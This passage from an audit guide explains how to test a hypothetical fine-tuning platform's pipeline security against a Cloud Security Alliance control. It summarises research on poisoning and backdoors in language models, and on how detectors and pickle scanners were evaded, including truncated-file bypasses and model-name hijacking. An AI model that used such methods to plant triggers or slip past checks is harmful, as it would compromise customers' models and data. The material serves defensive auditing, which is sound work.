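P's best chance of discovering this would have been to ask on the upload form, "Did a language model write or edit these examples? If so, which one, and who operated it?" An honest answer wouldn't have proved anything about the data, but it would have led P and the customer to the contractor.

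### How many bad examples an attacker needs

Researchers first worried about data from the public web. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. OWASP cites the same work for a different weakness. Some datasets are lists of web links, so the content behind the links can change after somebody approves the list. If P gets its general examples this way, it has to hash the downloaded content, because the hash of the list would stay the same even if the content changed.

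Studies at the time usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

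The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for the largest models, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave similar results.

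The experiments used simple behaviours, and the researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. So P shouldn't treat a dataset as safe because it has fewer than 250 suspicious records.

Later work further weakens the case for a fixed threshold. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same and varied only which poisoned examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Most evaluations choose poisoned examples at random, so a filter that performs well may have been tested only against weak attacks.

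In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. An attacker who controls only a few records therefore probably needs conspicuous ones, while someone who supplies most of the file can use examples that look harmless. In the contractor's case, about 90 percent of the data would still be poisoned after P's general examples were added.

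Small numbers of poisoned records are also hard to find by reading samples. If 50 of the software company's 20,000 records were poisoned, a reviewer who read 500 at random would miss all 50 about 28 percent of the time. With ten poisoned records, the figure would be 78 percent. Even if the sample included a poisoned record, the reviewer would have to recognise it by reading it.

### How well detection works

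Under DSP-21, the auditor checks that a platform has automated monitoring for poisoned data. P could pass this check by running a filter, but filters differ greatly in what they catch.

| Method | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the data for unusual words, or asking a language model to judge it | Caught 100 percent of examples containing an odd trigger word | Caught less than 6 percent of Phantom Transfer examples |
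| Having another model paraphrase every answer | Reduced one Phantom Transfer attack from 33 to 8 percent | Reduced another only from 80 to 60 percent |
| Asking the finished model direct questions | Flagged every test of a simple Phantom Transfer model | Flagged 30 percent of tests of a clean model, and did much worse when the behaviour needed a trigger |
| Comparing the finished model with the original | Identified 45 of 53 successful attacks on particular tasks | Passed 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean when the attacked task was missing from its list |

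The first three rows come from Draganov and colleagues, who tested 11 defences that work on the data. Some were given information that no real defender would have, such as a full description of the attack. A classifier trained on the poisoned examples themselves stopped one of four attacks. The other filters flagged about as many harmless examples as poisoned ones, so they were little better than guessing. The researchers didn't formally test whether human reviewers would do better.

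Paraphrasing may work better against cruder attacks. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) presents rewriting as a defence, partly because nobody yet knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model. P would need customers' permission, because rewriting would change the style they are paying to teach the model.

*GradSentry* (2026) measures how each example would change the model's weights. Poisoned examples tend to spread their effect more evenly than clean ones. Software can do this without anyone reading the data, which would suit P, but the auditor should ask how the method performs on data like P's, because results may not carry over. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated published attacks and got a result that differed from the original, possibly because it used different models to write the poisoned text and judge the outcome.

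The comparison in the last row is the most practical for P because it doesn't use the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) used attacks from *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning data, and added others that plant a whole sentence. The attacks made a model insert particular content whenever it did a particular task. For example, one model put "Guatemala" into 87 percent of its short poems. In the main test, each training set mixed 1,000 harmless examples with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

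The method compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's on 141 tasks and picks the three with the largest differences. It then collects 90 answers per task and looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. It identified the attacked task in 56 of the 108 poisoned models in the main test. Many of the other models had been poisoned by weak attacks and rarely produced the planted content.

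P has both versions of every model, so it could run this test on all 1,200 adapters. For a model of the size tested, generating the answers takes about seven minutes of graphics-processor time per adapter, or roughly 136 hours a year, plus the time for the first step. Investigating false alarms may take more time. The method flagged one of 30 clean models, and at that rate P would investigate about 40 harmless adapters a year. The real number could be higher, because some false alarms came from words that a model had properly learned from its training task. An insurance assistant, for example, should repeat insurance phrases that the original model never used.

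P would also have to add its customers' tasks to the list. If the list lacked "replying to insurance claims", the method would probably miss an attack on that task. The auditor can test P's version by having P train an adapter for the test customer on harmless data with 50 planted examples, and seeing whether P's staff notice.

### What P can claim about its data

P's sales page might make the following claims. The auditor can support some of them fully, some with limits, and two not at all.

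| Claim | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|
| "We encrypt your data." | Yes, for every location the auditor tested |
| "Our staff open your files only with a reason." | Yes, if the access logs are complete and each entry has a ticket |
| "We trained your adapter on the file you approved." | Yes, if the hashes cover the whole route. P can't yet claim this for any job, because its check starts after preprocessing. |
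| "We delete your data after 30 days." | Yes, for the copies in the inventory. The adapter may still contain traces. |
| "We never train our own models on your data." | Only that the auditor found no sign of it in the systems and period examined |
| "We screen every dataset for poisoning." | Yes, if the filter ran on every job. The claim needs a description of what the filter can catch. |
| "Your training data is free of poisoning." | No current test can support this |
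| "Your adapter has no hidden behaviour." | No current test can support this either, and the behaviour could also have come from the pre-trained model |

P can replace the last two claims with a measured result: "We ran our filter on all 1,200 datasets. In a test in September, it found 46 of 50 planted examples that contained an unusual trigger phrase, and none of the 50 planted examples that did not." Customers may find this less comforting, but they will know which attacks they still have to look for themselves.

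## Testing how pre-trained models are obtained, stored and passed on

The MDS-01 check on datasets also covers pre-trained models, but again gives no specific tests. The auditor can take tests from five other controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines.

| Control | What it requires | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-02, scanning | A scan at each stage of the service and at each handover | The tool found no dangerous code that it recognises |
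| MDS-08, checksums | A comparison of hashes at least once a year and after any change of hands | The files are the same as when someone recorded the hash |
| MDS-09, signatures | A check whenever a model changes hands or software loads it from storage | The holder of a particular key vouched for exactly these files |
| MDS-12, open models | A risk assessment with periodic reviews | P has considered the risks of using Model A |
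| MDS-13, file formats | Secure formats where applicable | Opening the weight files should not run code |

A model can pass all five and still behave badly. If the maker of Model A had planted a backdoor, it could still publish the correct hash, sign the files and use a safe format.

At each handover, the auditor checks whether P has the right model, whether anyone has changed it, who could have changed it, and what P recorded.

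| Handover | Right model | Unchanged | Access | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker to P's store | Maker's own account, fixed version | Hashes match the maker's | Two named people can admit a model | Source, version, hashes, scan result |
| Store to training job | Version the customer chose | Signature check before loading | Jobs can read but not write | Job number and model hash |
| Job to registry | Customer and job number attached | P signs the adapter when the job ends | Only that job can write the file | Hashes of the adapter and its base model |
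| Registry to serving | Right adapter on the right base | Signature check at every load | Serving software can only read | Time and result of each check |

### Getting the right files from the maker

P downloaded Model A from Hugging Face, where a model's identifier consists of an account name and a model name. If P's download script fetches whatever is currently under that identifier, P depends on the account still belonging to Model A's maker.

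When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register its name. Researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered several models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their server. When the platform deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited rights. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

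Users may notice a deleted account because downloads start to fail. A transferred model is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. If the old owner then deletes the account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops working and the same programs start fetching the stranger's files.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. P can protect itself by requesting a particular commit, because a stranger's replacement would not contain that commit and the download would fail. P can also keep its own copy of the files.

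The auditor searches P's code for model names, including default settings, comments and example notebooks, and lists those without a fixed version. For each one, the auditor checks whether the maker's account still exists and whether Hugging Face redirects the request. P then downloads the recorded version of Model A again, and the auditor compares it with the stored copy. If the maker has deleted its account, this comparison is impossible, and P's record from the original download may be the only evidence left.

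Model B's maker, by contrast, delivers the weights directly to P's storage. The maker's account there should be able to add a new version but not overwrite an old one. Otherwise, an intruder in the maker's systems could replace the weights of version 2.2 without changing its name.

P mainly has to restrict its own staff's write access to Model A, because anyone can download that model. For Model B, P has to restrict both read and write access. The auditor can test the write restrictions by logging in as an ordinary engineer and trying to overwrite a test model in the store.

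MDS-12 applies to Model A because its weights are public. Attackers can study the weights for as long as they like and test attacks on their own machines before using them against P's customers. The auditor looks for a risk assessment from when P adopted the model, evidence of later reviews, and a named person who follows the maker's security advice. An assessment that P wrote at launch and never reviewed would fail the requirement for periodic review.

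### What a hash proves and what a signature adds

Matching hashes show that two copies are identical. As with datasets, P can't use a hash to detect changes made before it computed that hash. P should get the maker's hash from a source other than the model's download page if there is one, since an intruder who controls the maker's account could change both the model and the hash on that page.

A signature connects the files to a signer. The signer computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature belongs to that hash. If somebody changes one weight, the hash changes and the check fails.

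A model is usually a folder of files, so signing only the weights would leave gaps. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing the whole folder, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented in June 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A program computes a hash of every file and writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of file paths and their hashes.
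2. The signer signs the manifest, along with any extra information such as the model's version.
3. The program saves the signature separately and leaves the model's files as they were.
4. The recipient computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that this method verifies weights, settings and tokenizer files together. If P hashed only the weights, someone could add hidden instructions without changing the hash by editing the chat template, a small file that determines how software arranges a conversation for the model.

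Signers can use a company certificate, a certificate they issued themselves, or Sigstore, a service that lets them sign with an existing online identity instead of keeping a long-term key. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the signer's expected identity and the service that vouches for it. P has to set both correctly because anyone can sign a model. To test this, the auditor signs a harmless model with their own identity and tries to load it with P's software, which should refuse it even though the signature is valid.

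NVIDIA has used the specification since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, and calls itself the first major model hub to offer this. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and later extend it to datasets. There seems to be no public count of signed models in 2026, and the auditor shouldn't assume that the maker of an open-weight model signs its files.

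The signer may also be someone other than the model's maker. NVIDIA's catalogue marks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as signed. NVIDIA's signature shows that the copy is the one NVIDIA published, but not that Meta approved the files.

If Model A has no signature, P can sign its own copy when it admits the model. That signature would reveal later changes, but it can't show what happened before P received the files. The auditor should record that the maker offers no signature, so that nobody mistakes P's signature for the maker's.

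Checking even a large model before every job would take P little time. If Model A has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes, a modern server can hash it in under a minute, so checks before all 1,200 jobs would take less than 20 hours of machine time a year. The annual check under MDS-08 is still useful for models that P rarely loads, such as an old version kept in case a new one fails.

The auditor can test both controls by changing one byte in a copy of a test model and loading the copy with P's software. The software should stop and alert somebody. If it only logs a warning and continues, P detects the tampering but still trains on the altered model.

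### Files that run code when software opens them

Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. A malicious file can therefore steal a password or open a network connection while a program loads the weights.

Scanners read the instructions in a model file without running them and look for dangerous functions. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. By April 2025, Protect AI, another security company, had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. Protect AI's count is much larger partly because it includes suspicious features, which may be harmless.

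Scanners also miss malicious files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used, had not flagged. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way, and the pickle data broke off after the harmful instructions. Picklescan could not process the broken data properly, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the break. Later that year, JFrog disclosed three more ways to get past Picklescan, which the tool's developers had blocked in September.

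Restricting what a pickle file can do has also failed. PyTorch has a loading option that is supposed to accept only weights, but before version 2.6 a malicious file could run code even with this option on. Hive Security recommends the safetensors format instead, because it has no mechanism for running code when a program loads the file.

Accepting only safetensors files is safer for P than relying on a scanner to recognise every malicious pickle file. In a test environment, the auditor can submit a pickle file that creates an empty text file when a program loads it. The auditor then submits it again with a ".safetensors" extension, and a third time with the end of its data cut off. P's software should reject all three. If the scanner crashes on the third, P should treat that file as having failed the scan.

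Some models may be available only as pickle files. P can convert them, but the conversion program may have to open the original file, which could run code contained in it. P should therefore convert the files on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access. Under MDS-13, the auditor also assesses the security of such conversions.

The Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers and application providers to record each scan's settings, model, time, stage and result, and to quarantine a model immediately if a scan finds a critical problem. P would do well to follow this advice and to record the scanner's version too. For example, if P had scanned a pickle file with Picklescan in June 2025, a clean result would be weak evidence because the tool still had the three flaws that JFrog found, and P should have scanned the file again after the fix.

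### Passing on the fine-tuned adapter

When a training job ends, P has produced a new model file and should give its customers the kind of evidence it wants from the makers of Models A and B. P is both a model producer and a model consumer, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has separate sections for these two roles.

The Coalition for Secure AI defines three maturity levels for model signing. A company at level 1 signs each model as a file. At level 2, it also links the signature to the models and other inputs used to make the file. Level 3 adds signed statements that software can compare with the company's policies.

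P needs level 2 because an adapter and a base model can both have valid signatures and still be mismatched versions. P should therefore include the job number, the customer and the base model's hash in the information it signs, so that the serving software can refuse a mismatched pair.

To test this, the auditor swaps the two test customers' adapters in storage but leaves the file names as they were. P signed both files, so software that checks only for P's signature will accept them. The software should also check that the customer named in the signed information is the one making the request.

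MDS-09 requires a check at every load, and serving software may load the same adapter many times because it typically fetches an adapter when a request arrives and removes it when memory runs short. Suppose the serving log for September has 31,400 adapter loads, but the verification log has only 104 entries, one for each adapter released that month. P is then checking adapters only at release, which is a finding. Adding the missing checks should take little computing time, since hashing a 100-megabyte adapter takes about a second or less.

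P's signing key needs protection too. If any training job can request a signature for any file, an intruder who controls one job can get a forged adapter signed. The signing service should accept only the output of a job that has just finished, and it should log each signature. If the log shows 1,203 signatures for P's 1,200 jobs, P has to explain the three extra signatures.

MDS-08 also requires P to tell its customers the results of its checksum checks. If P lets customers download adapters trained on Model A, it can email each customer the adapter's hash, separately from the download. The auditor downloads a test customer's adapter, computes its hash and compares it with the emailed one.

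### Looking for backdoors in the weights

All these checks concern the files and the people who handled them. Microsoft distinguishes malware in a model's files, which ordinary security tools can look for, from a backdoor in its weights, which contains no code.

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger phrase. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation. Because models memorise parts of their training data, this can make a backdoored model repeat some of the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner then extracts recurring phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

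The scanner needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy of the model or prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the response varied, such as when a trigger makes a model write insecure code.

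Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. The formula used for sampling jobs gives an upper limit of about 21 percent for the true rate, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, P would have to investigate about 250 harmless adapters a year if it scanned all 1,200.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested a different method on many more clean models. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and produces a one-page list of the words that the change affects most. A language model then reads this list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and judges whether the fine-tuning did anything else that matters for security. The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to a different address whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

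| Models reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 |
| Main backdoor, adapter only | 0 of 48 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request added | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| No backdoor | 7 of 320 |

The language model's flags depended on the lines that revealed the main backdoor. When Bulut removed those lines, the model flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut removed the same number of other lines, it flagged 41. But a short script that looked for new words in web addresses did almost as well, and the difference could have been chance. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

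P trains adapters, so the second row matters most. The adapters in the test changed only the model's attention layers, but half of the page depended on changes in another part of the model. P's results might differ if its adapters change more layers, but P would have to test this. The language model did much better when it instead read a comparison of how the original and fine-tuned models responded to six ordinary tasks, flagging 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters.

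A detector can also flag a clean model because it was trained with unusual settings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test based on weight changes flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the changes eliminated both false positives, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that run. P's customers choose their own training settings, so an error rate measured under other settings may not apply to their models.

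Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning can't reveal a backdoor that was already in Model A when P downloaded it. Bulut's method assumes the base model is trustworthy. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) avoids this assumption by training a different model, the reference, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The next step is to look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

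They tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how well the method ranked the groups related to each backdoor, with 1 as a perfect score. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For one with a fixed trigger word, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17. P would get a list of suspicious prompts that somebody would have to read and interpret. The researchers had also hand-picked some test topics close to the triggers, so P might miss a backdoor on a topic absent from its own list.

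In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on the longest research programme in this area, several years of work for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They found that analysing weights worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger was more successful but needed far more computing power. They call language models an unsolved problem and recommend checking where models came from as one of several defences.

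MDS-02 doesn't clearly require P to look for backdoors. The control covers scanning for "vulnerabilities and attacks", which could include backdoors, and the Alliance advises companies to research which attacks scanners can detect in model files. A reasonable auditor would expect P to have considered tools such as Microsoft's and recorded its decision. But the auditor would struggle to justify a finding based only on P not using one while the error rates are so uncertain.

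P also needs a plan for when a scanner flags a model. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop exploitable weaknesses without an attacker, so a flag doesn't prove that anyone tampered with Model A. P can't count on removing a confirmed backdoor, so it would have to withdraw the model, use the hashes in its job records to find every adapter trained on it, and retrain those adapters on a different base.

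## Rating the findings and reporting them

After the tests, the auditor has a list of failures, some far more serious than others. MDS-01 is one control, so the auditor has to turn the list into findings, rate them and reach a single conclusion that P's customers can use.

### The four parts of a finding

US government auditing standards divide a finding into four parts. The criterion is what should have happened, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause explains the gap between them. The effect is the harm that the gap caused or could have caused.

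An engineer switched off the hash check in August. The criterion for this finding is P's own procedure, which has software compare hashes before every job. The condition is that about 69 jobs ran without the comparison. The effect is that P can't show that the datasets for those jobs stayed unchanged after preprocessing, though this doesn't show that somebody altered them.

Finding the cause usually takes the most work. "An engineer switched the check off" only repeats the condition. The auditor needs to find out why one person could do this alone and why nobody noticed for three weeks. If the report stops at "human error", P will probably retrain the engineer without changing the switch.

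### Rating severity without a published scale

The Cloud Security Alliance gives no severity scale for MDS-01. A&A-06, the matrix's control on fixing audit findings, requires a "risk-based corrective action plan", but the auditor and P have to decide how to measure the risk. They should decide before testing starts, while neither knows which rating would suit P.

Existing severity scales are poorly suited to these findings. ISO certification auditors classify nonconformities as major or minor, which is too coarse for setting deadlines. The scores security teams give software flaws don't suit procedural failures, such as a mailbox that nobody reads.

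The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduces a maturity model for scoring groups of controls. Linford & Co explain that scores in the Alliance's older cloud certification run from 1 to 15, and that the lowest band means "no formal approach". But a maturity score rates how well a company manages an area overall, so P could earn a good score for managing access and still have one permission that exposes every customer.

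The following scale would work for P. The time allowed runs from the day the auditor tells P about the finding.

| Rating | When it fits | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A single intrusion or mistake could expose or alter several customers' data or models | Two working days to contain it, 30 days to fix it |
| High | A single intrusion or mistake could seriously harm one customer, or a lesser harm could reach many | 30 days |
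| Medium | Harm would need two things to go wrong, or would be limited and easy to reverse | 90 days |
| Low | The protection works, but a rule or record is wrong | Next annual review |

The rating should not depend on how hard the repair is, or on whether anyone has suffered harm yet. P may have been lucky.

P may also argue that another safeguard made up for the missing one. The auditor can borrow the payment-card standard PCI DSS's rules for such compensating measures, which must provide a similar level of defence and go beyond what the company already had to do. The measure must also have been working during the lapse, and the auditor has to test it. A memo reminding engineers to be careful would not change a finding's rating, but the auditor could reasonably lower the hash-check finding from high to low if P's storage had blocked all changes to prepared datasets throughout August.

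### Three findings at Platform P

Three of P's findings are listed below, and each raises a different rating problem. In a real report, the owner would be a named person.

| | Policy omits fine-tuning | Jobs can read other customers' storage | Customer not told of a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | MDS-01 requires P to define policies for pipeline security | P's access procedure lets each job read only its own customer's data | P's contract promises notice of a model change within 72 hours |
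| Condition | The security policy that P approved on 12 January 2026 covers only hosted inference | From February, any job on the new scheduler could read all 40 customers' folders | One of 17 affected customers got no notice that P was replacing version 2.1 of Model B with 2.2 |
| Evidence | Signed policy, P's product list, interviews with two engineers | On 9 September, a test job opened the second test customer's file | Bounced email of 15 May, serving log, call to the customer on 14 September |
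| Cause | P wrote the policy before it sold fine-tuning, and reviewers never compared it with the product list | Engineers reused a broad test identity during the move, and nothing compares permissions with the procedure | The contact had left, and bounced notices go to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Effect | No approved rule on who may admit a base model or switch off a check | One compromised job could have copied every customer's training data | The customer's application ran an untested combination for 119 days |
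| Rating | Medium | Critical | High |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of platform engineering | Head of customer support |
| Deadline | 15 December | 11 September to contain, 9 October to fix | 14 October |
| Retest | Compare the new policy with the five aspects, and ask two engineers to find the rule on admitting a model | Repeat the attempt from jobs started in every possible way | Send all 40 customers an unannounced test notice, and see whether staff follow up on failures |

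The missing policy is the easiest finding to overrate, because the policy review comes first in the guideline and the gap is easy to spot. P's engineers have an approved training procedure, which is out of date in places but compensates for part of the gap, so a medium rating is fair.

P would probably contest the critical rating for storage. Its customers can't upload code, so P could argue that no outsider can misuse a job's permissions. But the start-up script that the auditor found while testing the code brings outside code into P's jobs. The two weaknesses look worse together than either does alone, so the auditor should check the whole list of findings for such combinations before settling any rating.

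The missing notice is a high finding. Alone, it would be medium, because it affected one customer, whose own tests later found no harmful change in the application. The rating rises to high because 14 of the 40 customer security contacts never answered P's test message, so P can't show that it could reach them in an emergency. P's status page mentioned the new version but didn't advise customers to retest, so it doesn't count as a compensating measure.

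### Fixing the findings

The auditor should tell P about a critical finding on the day of the test. Waiting for the final report would have left the storage open for several more weeks.

Suppose P gave each job its own identity by 11 September and closed the ticket. A week later, the auditor repeated the test. Jobs that came through P's admission software could no longer open the other customer's file, but a job started with the engineers' script for urgent cases still could. P then deleted the old identity, and a second retest on 22 September passed. Someone other than the owner should decide when a finding is closed, because P had closed the ticket a week before the retest showed that the fix was incomplete.

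Under A&A-06, the Cloud Security Alliance expects a platform provider to keep one register of findings across all its services, report progress regularly to people inside and outside the company, and keep evidence of each repair, such as the settings before and after it. It also looks for deadlines in contracts with other companies. P can repair its own mailbox, but it needs its customers to supply working contacts.

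P also has to decide what to tell its customers about the storage finding. Suppose P only started logging access to these folders on 1 May. The logs contain no sign of misuse since then, but P has no evidence either way for February to April. Its lawyers would have to work out whether any law requires a notice. Even if none does, all 40 customers would want to know about the finding, and P should also tell them that it has no access logs for those three months.

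### Wording the overall conclusion

"Not met" is the more honest conclusion for the period, because a single failure exposed every customer for seven months. A high score based on the number of checks P passed would be misleading. Another auditor might prefer "partly met", which is defensible if the storage finding appears in the same sentence.

A suitable text, dated 30 October 2026, might read:

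> This audit tested Platform P's fine-tuning service in all regions from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 against control MDS-01 of the AI Controls Matrix, version 1.1, using the auditing guidelines for platform providers. P did not meet the control in this period. From February to September, a training job could read the stored data of every fine-tuning customer. The auditor could not establish whether anyone used this access before 1 May. P has corrected the fault, and a retest on 22 September found no remaining access. P's security policy still omits fine-tuning. The attached register lists every finding and its status. The audit covered P's policies, job scheduling, training code, handling of datasets, stored copy of Model A and release of adapters. Software compared the records of all 1,200 jobs, and the auditor examined 118 by hand. The audit did not cover how the makers of Models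 A and B trained them, the storage of Model B (because its licence bars outsiders), the content of customers' training files, or hidden behaviour in adapters. For the cloud company's data centres, the auditor relied on a SOC 2 report covering a period that ends in March 2026. The conclusion does not cover changes that P made after 30 September 2026.

P's sales staff will want a shorter statement. They can say that an independent auditor examined the service and that P has corrected the critical finding. They shouldn't say that P's pipeline is "secure" or "AICM compliant", because the auditor concluded neither.

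### Self-assessment and independent assessment in the STAR registry

Many customers will never see this text. They are more likely to look P up in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR registry, where AI services can be listed after very different amounts of checking. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the options as of November 2026.

| Listing | Basis | Who checks it |
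|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The AI-CAIQ questionnaire, completed by the company | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1 with a Valid-AI-ted badge | The same questionnaire, after automated scoring | Software |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security certificate, extended to the AI Controls Matrix | Certification body |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management certificate, extended to the matrix | Certification body |
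| Level 2, both ISO standards | Both certificates, extended to the matrix | Certification body |
| Level 2, SOC 2 | SOC 2 report that also covers the matrix | Accounting firm |

Every Level 2 route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed the automated scoring, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. When the Alliance launched Level 2 in November 2025, ISO/IEC 42001 was the only route, so many older descriptions are out of date. Few companies took part at first. In January 2026, Andesite AI became the third company in the world to reach Level 2, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026), which was based on the company's announcement.

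SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) describes Valid-AI-ted as a language model that grades a company's written answers. This grading is easy to mistake for an audit. It might well flag a vague answer about storage permissions, but it can't test whether one customer can open another's files.

P's answer for MDS-01 could honestly differ from the audit's conclusion, because the audit covers a year and the questionnaire describes the service when P answers. In August, "Yes" would have been false, even if P had not known it. By November, with the storage fixed and a date set for the new policy, P could answer "Yes" and disclose the remaining gap, since the Alliance allows this for minor gaps.

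Customers also need to check which questionnaire a company completed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026) covers a service with "training" in its name, but in summer 2026 it contained only a self-assessment against the older cloud matrix, which has no Model Security domain. The company did nothing wrong by publishing that self-assessment, but it contains no information about MDS-01.

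### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 add

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A certification body could find all this at P without testing what a training job can read. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the certificate as proof that the management system exists, and uses the matrix to add specific controls. Certification bodies for Level 2 must meet the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) as well as ISO's rules for such bodies.

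The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report can show more of the evidence than a certificate does, because a Type II report lists the auditor's tests and their results. An ordinary SOC 2 examination covers access control, so it could have caught P's storage permission, but only if P had included fine-tuning in its system description. For the STAR route, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) cover an extended examination called SOC 2+.

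The AICPA, the US accountants' body that sets the rules for SOC 2, has proposed new criteria for judging a company's controls and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). P's SOC 2 report for 2026 would still follow the existing rules.

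P could also seek certification. HITRUST offers platforms an AI security certification with up to 44 requirements, valid for one or two years. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents. Neither certification would replace a test of MDS-01.

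### Who may assess P

Under A&A-02, P needs an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to look for conflict-of-interest declarations and to confirm that the assessors are independent of P's engineering teams and of every company that supplies a component. The assessment also has to cover the whole service, including connected third-party models, and the year's important changes. A&A-03 calls for assessments in response to significant changes, and P's move to a new scheduler in February was one. An assessment in March might have found the storage problem six months earlier.

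Some threats to an auditor's independence are less obvious than a family tie. A consultant who wrote P's training procedure shouldn't audit it the following year. Some vendors of software that collects audit evidence also recommend an auditor or include one in the price. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns against any arrangement that limits an auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. P's auditor should be able to collect evidence directly from P's systems, even if P's compliance software has already collected it.

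### Are such reports reliable?

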